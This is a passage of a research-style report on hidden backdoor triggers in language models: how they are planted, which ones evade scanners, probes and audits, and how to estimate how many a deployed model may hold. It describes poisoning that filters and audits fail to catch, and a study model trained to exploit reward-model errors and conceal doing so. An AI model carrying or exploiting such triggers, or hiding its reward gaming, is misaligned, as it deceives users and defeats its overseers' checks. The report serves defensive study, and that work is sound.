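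Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft measured how often such partial activation happens (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They planted a five-token trigger in models from several families, then tried random selections of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often reacted to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models reacted less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words the attacker hadn't chosen could also bring out harmful answers.

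Testers can't count on this, though. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted rarely reacted to a similar but wrong trigger.

Someone who has the weights can also use gradients to search for the trigger. Training uses gradients to estimate how a small change to each weight would affect the output. A tester can use them to estimate how changing each input token would affect the output, which ranks the whole vocabulary at once. The ranking is approximate because a token can't change by a small amount. The tester also has to choose a target output, which requires guessing the payload.

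Finally, a model may have memorised some of its poisoned examples. These contain the trigger, so a tester who can get the model to output them does not need to search through possible strings.

### Triggers that are not strings

These shortcuts mostly assume that the trigger is a piece of text. The backdoors of Wen and colleagues respond to the length of the input instead. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is who is speaking, and the paper cites other backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model or when several fragments have appeared over a conversation. A tester can't list candidates for conditions like these, and there may be no trigger phrase for the model to output.

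In one case, even knowing the trigger would not have exposed the backdoor before the model was adapted to a new task. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, a backdoor in image classifiers that works only when the image contains the trigger and the user has adapted the model with a lightweight method called prompt learning. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before the adaptation, the same as in a clean model, and on nearly 99% afterwards. The researchers tried six published defences, and two of them rated every poisoned model as clean.

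Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are easier to hit by chance because many different prompts satisfy them, but they are hard to work out systematically. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the payload to the trigger. They looked for changes to a model's internal state that produced the payload, then tried to interpret those changes as a condition. This recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though the researchers already knew the payload.

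### What cryptography makes possible

An attacker who builds the backdoor deliberately, instead of leaving it to training, can come much closer to a trigger that no one else can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier.

Their most general construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can attach a signature to any message, which others can check but can't forge. The dishonest company adds a signature check to the model, so that an input with a valid signature changes the output. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The guarantee holds as long as there is no efficient way to forge signatures. Even someone who has seen triggered inputs can't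 make new ones, and the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

Someone who can read the weights might still see the signature check. But for two simple kinds of network whose first layer consists of random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a company can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honest one, even with the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden, tightly connected group of points in a large random graph. The proofs don't cover language models.

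Draguns and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) says they built cryptographic functions directly into the weights. A password file stores a scrambled form of each password, and anyone can check a guess against it, but computing the password from the scrambled form is practically impossible. Similarly, if the cryptographic functions are hard to reverse, someone who can read every weight still can't make the payload appear without the trigger. Such a backdoor is called unelicitable. It may still be detectable, since a reader of the weights might notice the unusual circuit.

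All these constructions require control of the weights or of the randomness in training, so an insider or a supplier of finished models could use them, but an outsider who can only publish text could not.

### Can ordinary poisoning do the same?

Kaneko proved that poisoning can't plant a secret trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples, at least when the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. These labels show which inputs come with the payload and which with a normal answer. Training turns the labelled examples into a rule for telling triggers from other inputs, so a defender with equally many of them could run the same training and get an equally accurate rule.

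Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position fell in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender's models reached 85–93%. Under a hard rule that combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the backdoored models and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

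But the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who doesn't know the trigger won't have. The theorem makes it unlikely that poisoned web text could plant a cryptographically protected trigger, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the triggers such text does plant.

In another experiment, a gradient search supplied the missing examples. The trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to be present, and the search was given the payload. With one or two strings, the defender could reconstruct the rule from as few examples as when the examples were perfect. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed.

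### A competition to find triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an early public test. The organisers poisoned five copies of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy had its own trigger, which made it comply with harmful requests. Twelve teams each submitted one guess at the trigger for each model.

The teams had a lot of help. They had the weights, knew the payload and could use a separate model that scored answers for harmfulness. Poisoned examples also made up 25% of the preference data, to make the backdoors strong. The teams could submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which still left more than 10^22 possibilities. One team found one trigger exactly and a second trigger except for its last character.

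The two best teams compared the models with each other. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, and training shifts these numbers most for tokens that are unusually common in the poison. The winning team therefore kept only tokens whose numbers differed strongly between one model and all the others. For four of the five models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates. With 62 tokens, there are about 900 million possible five-token strings, few enough for a search guided by the harmfulness scores. The organisers point out that a real tester is unlikely to have several versions of the same model with different poison.

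For one model, the winning team's string led to more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. A string that makes a model misbehave therefore does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Clean models have such strings too, as jailbreaks show, so a useful scanner must also avoid flagging clean models.

### Making the model recite its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs neither sibling models nor the training data. It works in four steps.

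- The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes such a message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
- It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
- It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes the fragment, the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and its answer differs sharply from the normal one.
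- It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The first of the three signs concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of the text. When a backdoored model processes the ordinary part of the prompt, it draws very little on the trigger.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When triggered, 41 of them produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of those. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

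These are the best results so far for recovering unknown string triggers from language models, but the conditions were favourable. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning until the models stopped improving, which encourages memorisation. The last step also used separate tests for fixed sentences and for insecure code, so a different payload would need its own test. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the recitation step on one of their own backdoored models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Nobody appears to have tried the scanner on a trigger planted by a few hundred documents in pretraining, the case that matters most for attacks by outsiders.

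### Looking for the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that suits triggers defined by meaning. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal state on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The team then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the internal states still differ.

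One model quoted a villain when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series ranked in the top 5%. A person reading the top of the list could guess the trigger from these related prompts.

The method ranked groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models the team tested. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, its rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, while random orderings scored 0.16 to 0.31. But the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method isn't expected to help find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no neighbours in meaning, and its strengths are largely the opposite of the recitation scanner's.

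A contest in early 2026 suggests that triggers are much harder to find in a large model. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, participants got the full weights and an online service that showed the models' internal states. The contest also included a small warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays that about 15 people found the warm-up trigger, three fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street intended and often went off when someone just mentioned the general subject, which is another case of partial activation.

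### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A developer doesn't have to find a trigger in advance if a monitor can recognise it in use. Using the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that recognising a trigger in use can be surprisingly easy.

Their monitor is a linear probe, which measures how far a model's internal state points in a chosen direction. To find the direction, they gave the model a question, such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and subtracted one internal state from the other. They then measured the model's internal state along this direction on new prompts, before it had written an answer. A randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. They chose the question without using the trigger or the payload.

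The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the trigger must have changed the internal state greatly. The team warns that this may be an artefact of how it planted the backdoors. Other backdoors change the internal state in less obvious ways. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless trigger, planted in pretraining, that switches its output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through much of the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with similar backdoors, but only after comparing the models' internal states on known triggered prompts with those on controls.

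Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a monitor catches 99% of triggered prompts but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches. That might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second automatic check, but not if a person has to read each flagged prompt. A probe also can't reveal the backdoor before the model is in use unless the trigger appears during testing.

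### An audit with and without the training data

The best evidence on the value of training data comes from a blind experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it did. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

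Four teams who knew none of this had to find out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its training data and weights succeeded, and each team's total work came to 1.5, 10 and 31 hours respectively. The fourth team could only send prompts. After more than 70 hours of work, it had found less than 15% of the odd behaviours and had not discovered the cause.

One researcher solved it fastest, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal state into features and shows which training texts activate each one. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours, and one of the features it activated was also active on the invented documents. A team without this tool started the model's replies with a supposedly private scratchpad and read hundreds of continuations. These repeatedly mentioned reward models, which gave the team something to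 search for in the data. By then the team had also found the documents by chance, through an invented name that appeared twice.

The teams differed in size and experience, so the hours don't measure precisely how much each kind of access helps. Their task also differed from a search for a backdoor in two important ways. The model was easier to investigate because it had no narrow trigger and showed its odd habits in many ordinary conversations. The invented documents also described the whole scheme in plain language and made up one part in 10,000 of the data. The 250 documents in the largest gibberish experiment made up a share about 60 times smaller and contained no explanation. Poison whose rule is written out in prose, like that of Hu and colleagues, should be easier to find by searching for its meaning.

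### Poison with nothing to find in it

Reading the training data does not expose the poisoning if the individual examples look harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the source of the pro-British models mentioned earlier, also used a religion and two politicians as targets. As a check, the researchers first tested two filters on a conventional backdoor dataset, where a word-frequency filter and a language model acting as judge each caught every poisoned sample. On the new data, neither filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned samples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack, and both flagged clean data about as often.

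None of the 11 defences the team tried worked reliably. Rewriting every sample with another model cut the share of test questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named one of the politicians from 78% to 24%. For the United Kingdom, the share was higher with rewriting (52%) than without it (36%). A classifier trained on real poisoned samples, which defenders would not normally have, removed the effect for only one of the four targets.

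The team also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning a former US president made the models more likely to name a certain religion as their favourite. The trigger made audits of the finished models less effective. When auditors directly questioned a model that had a preference without a trigger, an AI judge found the model suspicious every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Direct questioning did much worse on the version with a trigger.

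However, the attack needs a lot of poisoned data. Unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, success depended on the poisoned share of the data. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the trigger version, half of the 50,000 examples were poisoned. An outsider who gets a few hundred documents into a huge corpus can't reach such a share, but a company that supplies fine-tuning data might. The payload was also only a stated preference, so these results don't show that a more dangerous behaviour could be hidden equally well.

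### Which triggers stay hidden?

The answer depends heavily on what the tester can access.

| Access | Method | What else it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questioning the model | A hint about what to look for | Marks and colleagues: failed after more than 70 hours |
| Internal states | Probe | A prompt that contains the trigger | Anthropic: ranked triggered prompts higher over 99% of the time |
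| Weights | Reciting the poison | A memorised string trigger | Bullwinkel and colleagues: 41 of 47 backdoors found |
| Weights | Comparison with sibling models | Siblings and a known payload | Rando and colleagues: one of five triggers found exactly |
| Weights | Comparison with a clean model | Test prompts close to the trigger | Haselhorst and colleagues: better than random for all eight models |
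| Training data and weights | Searching for suspicious documents | Poison that is recognisable as such | Marks and colleagues: three of three teams succeeded |

A flaw is untriggerable in practice if testers have almost no chance of producing the condition that activates it. A trigger of three or more arbitrary tokens that must match exactly is enough to make a backdoor untriggerable in practice for testers who can only send prompts. A backdoor that stays inactive until a later user adapts the model is also untriggerable in practice, unless testers adapt the model in the same way.

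A tester who has the model's weights can find most of the string triggers that researchers have planted by fine-tuning, though the search takes a lot of work. A string that the model has neither memorised nor learned loosely could still be out of reach. It is not known whether the pretraining backdoors that take the fewest resources to plant are of this kind. Even a tester with the weights and all the training data cannot activate a cryptographic trigger, but only someone who controls the training or the weights can plant one.

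Testing can set off triggers defined by a topic or situation, but finding them usually takes a lot of it. If a condition holds in one ordinary conversation out of 100,000, a million such conversations will include about ten examples. The tester still has to notice that something is wrong in those ten. In Lamerton and Roger's audits of loyal models, simple questioning revealed nothing even when the auditor knew the activating condition, so a subtle payload may be harder to recognise than to set off.

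## How many hidden triggers should one expect in a deployed model?

Testers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by comparing what different teams found. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals they can't see all at once. It can't count flaws that testers can't trigger, so an estimate of planted flaws has to start from the people who might plant them.

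### Why test results can't supply the number

Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Its 30 would then be half of about 60. In general,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws the teams found, m is the number on both lists and N is the estimated total. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about ten remain.

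Now suppose the model also has five untriggerable flaws. Neither team finds any of them, so the three inputs are still 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate is still 60, although the true total is now 65. The estimate would also be 60 if there were 5,000 untriggerable flaws.

Flaws that are merely hard to find can mislead the teams almost as badly, because the formula assumes that a team is equally likely to find any flaw. Suppose a model has 19 obvious flaws, which both teams find, and 231 obscure ones. If one team finds 21 of the obscure flaws and the other finds 11, about one should be on both lists by chance (21 × 11 / 231 = 1). The teams again report 40 and 30 flaws with 20 in common, but the true total is 250.

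More data doesn't solve this. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that if some animals are easier to detect than others, populations of very different sizes can produce practically the same observations, even in very large samples. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives examples. In one, biologists set traps six times and catch 100 different animals. Under one assumption about how catchability varies, they have missed about 22 animals, and under another about 15. Both assumptions predict exactly the same data, although every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught. In another example, the two answers are 83 and 156, and only an enormous sample could distinguish between them.

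Other statisticians have defended the method within limits. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the data can determine the population size if one assumes a particular family of distributions for catchability. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found that one type of estimate converges to a lower bound on the unseen share of the population. Neither result helps with animals that nobody can catch. Link notes that analysts usually respond by saying they are estimating only the observable part of the population. That may be good enough for counting animals, but hidden triggers belong to the unobservable part.

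### Bounding what users will encounter

If testers can estimate how often users will encounter an unknown flaw, they may not need to know how many flaws there are. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the estimate s/n for software, where n is the number of observations and s is the number of defects seen exactly once. If a million test conversations revealed ten failures that each occurred once, the chance that the next conversation shows a new failure would be about ten in a million.

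This is an upper bound only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk only 53% of the time. The bound also requires the test conversations to resemble real use.

An attacker who knows the trigger breaks that requirement. Ordinary users might have less than one chance in a trillion of typing it by accident, but the attacker can type it at any time. Kaur (2026) makes the same point about red teams in general in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. Without a further assumption, this puts no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of prompts.

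### Starting from the attackers

The alternative is to estimate how often someone succeeds in planting a backdoor. Let λ be the expected number of successful plantings in one model. Then

λ = the sum over attacker types of attempts × inclusion × survival × escape,

where attempts is the expected number of attempts on that model, inclusion is the chance that an attempt gets enough poison into training, survival is the chance that the resulting backdoor still works after all later training, and escape is the chance that the developer's screening then misses it. If plantings are independent of each other, the probability of at least one is

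P = 1 − e^(−λ).

The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Attacker | Attempts | Inclusion | Survival | Escape | Expected plantings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Insiders | 0.05 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Total | | | | | 0.436 |

With λ = 0.436, P is about 35%. For the outsiders alone, the formula puts the chance that every attempt fails at e^(−0.4), or 67.0%. Calculating it directly from their 20 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, gives 0.98^20, or 66.8%.

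P depends heavily on the number of attempts. It is about 4% with a tenth as many attempts of both kinds, and about 99% with ten times as many. Someone who considers all three cases equally likely should average the three probabilities, which gives 46%. Averaging the three values of λ before applying the formula would give 80%, which is wrong because it gives too much weight to scenarios with many plantings.

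The probability of at least one hidden trigger depends just as much on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose all the outsiders use the same method, and the 5% for survival is the chance that this method works at all. Then either all 20 attempts fail or some almost certainly succeed. The expected number of plantings is still 0.436, but the probability of at least one falls from 35% to about 8%, with nearly half of that coming from insiders. In practice, the 5% probably reflects both luck in each attempt and uncertainty about the method.

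### Which inputs have measurements?

| Input | Evidence | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' attempts | No count of attempts to plant backdoors | 20 per model |
| Outsiders' inclusion | Measurements of text extraction and some public filters | 0.5 |
| Outsiders' survival | Experiments with results from almost none to almost all | 0.05 |
| Insiders' attempts | A few cases of tampering, none with a hidden trigger | One per 20 models |
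| Insiders' inclusion | Follows from their access | 1 |
| Insiders' survival | Experiments on backdoors planted by fine-tuning | 0.8 |
| Escape from screening | Tests of particular filters on particular poison | 0.8 and 0.9 |

The best-measured quantity, the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found, doesn't appear in the formula. It determines how much poison an attacker has to place, so it affects inclusion and perhaps the number of people who try. Even if researchers knew that exactly 250 documents were enough for every model and payload, they still wouldn't know λ.

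Inclusion here also differs from the probability that a single web page is included, which may be well below 1%. An attacker makes up for a low probability per page by posting on many pages. An attacker who posts just enough to get 250 comments in on average will fall short about half the time, which could explain a value like 0.5. Posting twice as many would make success nearly certain if the estimate per page were right, but that estimate is very uncertain.

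Survival has a similar complication, because researchers usually report it as an attack success rate. A 5% success rate means that the backdoor works on 5% of triggered prompts, not that it has a 5% chance of surviving. Converting one figure into the other depends on what the attacker needs, since someone who can try the trigger a hundred times might be content with a weak backdoor. The survival estimate of 0.8 for insiders also assumes that they plant the backdoor late, because further fine-tuning has largely removed some backdoors.

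Unlike the number of attempts, the probabilities of inclusion, survival and escape can't exceed 1. If all 20 outsider attempts in the illustration got in, survived and went unnoticed, λ for outsiders would be 20. If the poison's chance of survival were 0.001 instead of 0.05, λ for outsiders would drop from 0.4 to 0.008, and insiders would account for most of the remaining 4% probability. Better experiments could therefore rule out some large estimates, but a precise estimate would require information about attackers.

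### One attacker, several triggers

λ is the expected number of successful plantings, but one planting can leave several triggers. Clarke and colleagues put five into a single model. If every successful attacker did the same, the expected number of triggers in the illustration would rise from 0.436 to 2.18, but the probability of at least one would still be 35%, because the number of successful attackers is unchanged. Putting 2.18 into the formula would wrongly give 89%, because each attacker plants all five triggers together.

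An average of about two triggers per model would therefore be misleading, because about 65% of models would have none and most of the others would have five.

Extra triggers also give testers more chances to find one. If testers have an independent 20% chance of finding each trigger, they miss a lone trigger 80% of the time but miss all five only 33% of the time. The extra triggers don't help testers if the attacker made all five impossible for them to set off.

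The same clustering can happen across models. Developers collect many of the same web pages, so one outsider's poisoned pages could plant the same backdoor in several models. The average number of triggers per model might be low even if several leading models shared a backdoor, and comparing those models would be less likely to expose it.

### What a clean test changes

Suppose testers have an independent probability d of finding each planted backdoor, and they find none. Each backdoor had a 1 − d chance of going unnoticed, so the expected number still present is λ(1 − d). The results below start from the illustrative 0.436.

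| Chance of finding a backdoor, d | Expected number after a clean test | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.436 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.432 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.218 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.044 | 4% |
| 99% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

If d is near zero, the test barely changes the estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't imply the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

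The escape term in the formula already accounts for the developer's own screening, so d should include only tests that go beyond it. Counting the same tests in both terms would make the model look safer than it is.

A clean test also changes the likely source of any remaining backdoor. Suppose the tests find 90% of outsiders' backdoors and none of the insiders'. The expected number becomes 0.04 from outsiders plus 0.036 from insiders, or 0.076 in total, and the probability of at least one drops to 7%. Insiders accounted for 8% of the expected backdoors before the test and 47% afterwards. Repeating the test would, at best, slightly reduce the expected number from outsiders, and it wouldn't change the number from insiders.

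Testers can measure d by planting backdoors in copies of a model and giving the copies to people who don't know the triggers. Kaur calls this kind of check a positive control and observes that developers often build such models but rarely report how many of them their tests catch. The tests' behaviour on clean models matters too. If a test flags a fraction q₁ of backdoored models and q₀ of clean ones, a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

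(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If a model passes a test that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, the odds that it is backdoored fall to a ninth of what they were. If the test instead flags 85% of clean models, a pass lowers the odds only to two thirds, even though the test catches just as many backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found 41 of 47 backdoors, which would make d about 87% for string triggers under favourable conditions. A real attacker may choose a different kind of trigger because published scanners don't find it, so a measured d is more likely to be too high than too low for a capable attacker.

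The required d depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release it only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most one in a hundred. For a clean result to justify release, tests would have to find about 98% of planted backdoors starting from the illustrative 35%, or about 77% starting from 4%.

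### Does a low cost mean many attempts?

If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a single person can do it, whereas perhaps only a state or a large company could try if it took billions of poisoned tokens. But the number of people able to do something is often far larger than the number who do it.

Internet crime is a useful comparison because most people use weak security, yet come to no serious harm in a typical year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to economics: an attack on many people has to be profitable on average, and many technically easy attacks aren't. For example, a criminal who knew the name of someone's dog might occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

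Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* extends the argument to the full cost of an attack, including finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Stolen bank passwords, for example, are worth little without people willing to receive the stolen money and pass it on. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

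Backdoors also take more money and effort than a single attempt suggests. In the illustration, an outsider's attempt succeeds 2% of the time, so to break even the attacker has to earn at least 50 times the cost of an attempt from each successful backdoor. The attacker may wait months for the model's release, and then has to find a system that uses the model, get the trigger into its input and profit from the result. Indirect prompt injection can sometimes achieve the same thing without poisoning, so an attacker who only wants money would probably try that first.

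The comparison with internet crime is weaker in one respect. Criminals have to choose among billions of users, most of whom aren't worth attacking, but an attacker doesn't need to search for AI targets because a few models have a very large share of all users. One successful backdoor could affect every system built on the model, and the same poisoned pages can reach several developers without extra work.

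More importantly, Herley restricts the argument to attackers who want money and leaves open which targets are most at risk from others. A government that wants access to a rival's systems doesn't need to make a profit, and neither does an activist who wants to damage AI models. Activists already publish poisoned text for free, though so far it seems meant to make models worse in general. The economic argument is a good reason to expect few attempts by commercial criminals, but a much weaker reason to expect few by states, which Banerjee and Aarne consider the most likely attackers.

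### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-documented recent case of a patient attacker comes from ordinary software. On some Linux systems, the software that handles remote logins loads code from xz Utils, a free program for compressing files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan exploited this.

Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021, and many useful contributions followed. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and urged him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like test data. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on an affected computer without logging in.

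Only someone with a particular secret key could use the backdoor, so testers could not have triggered it by trying different logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it through its side effects about five weeks after Jia Tan had added it. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) explains that he noticed logins using unusually high processing power and a tool for finding memory errors reporting problems. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, calls the discovery more or less accidental and says it came weeks before two major Linux systems would have included the backdoor.

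The case is relevant to the prior because it shows that at least one attacker was willing to spend years on a single backdoor. Writing the malicious code took much less work than gaining enough trust to add it. The case also shows that people can find a backdoor even when they cannot trigger it.

A backdoor in a language model would probably not cause the same symptoms. A model does nearly the same amount of computation for each token whatever its weights encode, so a backdoor would not normally slow it down. Inputs similar to the trigger might also activate the backdoor and expose it, but with some backdoors this rarely happens.

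The case is much less useful for estimating how common such attacks are. Cox describes it as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. One known case suggests about two in total if half of all such backdoors are eventually discovered, and about twenty if only one in twenty is. Nobody knows the actual share, because undiscovered backdoors can't be counted.

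### How much does the lack of known cases tell us?

Public evidence doesn't establish that anyone has planted a hidden trigger in a widely used AI model. The claim about DeepSeek's R1 remains unproven, and none of the known insider incidents involved a hidden trigger. Such triggers may be rare, or people may rarely discover them. A calculation can show how the number of triggers one should expect depends on how often they are discovered.

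Suppose there have been 100 widely used models, each with the illustrative λ of 0.436. We would then expect about 44 successful plantings. If each had a 10% chance of becoming publicly known, the chance of no known cases would be e^(−4.36), or about 1%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 65%. The lack of known cases is therefore strong evidence against frequent planting with a 10% chance of exposure, but it fits well with frequent planting and a 1% chance of exposure.

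The same evidence can help choose between the three values of λ considered earlier: 0.0436, 0.436 and 4.36. Treating all three as equally likely gave an average probability of 46%. The table shows how that average changes if none of the 100 models has a publicly known backdoor.

| Chance that a planted backdoor becomes public | Probability that a model has at least one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
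| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% |

Even a 1% chance that each planting is exposed changes the estimate a lot, mainly because it nearly rules out the highest value of λ. With four plantings in every model, there would have been over 400, and at least one would almost certainly have become public. So the lack of known cases is some evidence against frequent planting, even if triggers are very hard to detect.

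But the calculation is probably too reassuring. It assumes that backdoors are planted in different models independently and that all the models faced the same number of attempts. Many of these models were released before it was widely known that a few hundred documents could be enough, so future models may face more attempts. Some planted backdoors may also not have become public yet, because the attackers are waiting to use them or because developers found them and removed them without telling anyone.

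A chance of exposure as low as 0.1% seems hard to defend for backdoors in general, because attackers make mistakes, accomplices talk, and a backdoor that someone uses can leave traces. That figure is more plausible for a narrow class, such as well-made triggers that a state keeps in reserve and has never used. For that class, the lack of known cases is hardly any evidence that few exist.

### Planted and accidental flaws

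The prior above covers only flaws planted deliberately. Accidental flaws need no attacker, so a model could easily have thousands of them even if nobody has tried to attack it.

Ordinary software may also have an essentially unlimited supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities. Spring (2023) makes this argument in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, drawing on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. No method can therefore find every vulnerability in every program, but the theorem doesn't prove that any particular program has many. Spring also defines a vulnerability as anything that allows someone to violate a security policy, and policies differ between organisations. The number of flaws in a language model likewise depends on what counts as a flaw.

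The poison count gives a rough way to think about accidental triggers. A corpus of a billion documents can be divided into four million groups of 250. If one group in a million happened to link a rare condition to a strange behaviour as consistently as an attacker's documents do, a model might learn about four accidental triggers. If only one in a billion did, it would probably learn none. Nobody has measured this frequency, and natural documents are probably less consistent than an attacker's, so a model might need more of them. The experiments make accidental triggers plausible but don't show how many there are.

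An attacker can choose a trigger that tests are very unlikely to produce. Nobody chooses the conditions that set off accidental flaws, so some will be as rare as a planted trigger, but others will turn up in ordinary use. Users, like testers, encounter accidental flaws only by chance, so realistic tests can bound the risk to users even if the total number of flaws remains unknown. A flaw that appears once in a billion conversations will harm few people unless someone discovers its trigger and uses it deliberately.

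Spring recommends that organisations focus on fixing vulnerabilities quickly and building systems that can withstand them, since they will never find every flaw. That advice suits accidental flaws in AI models, because removing one leaves many others. Planted triggers are probably far fewer, and someone is ready to use them, so finding one could remove much more of the risk.
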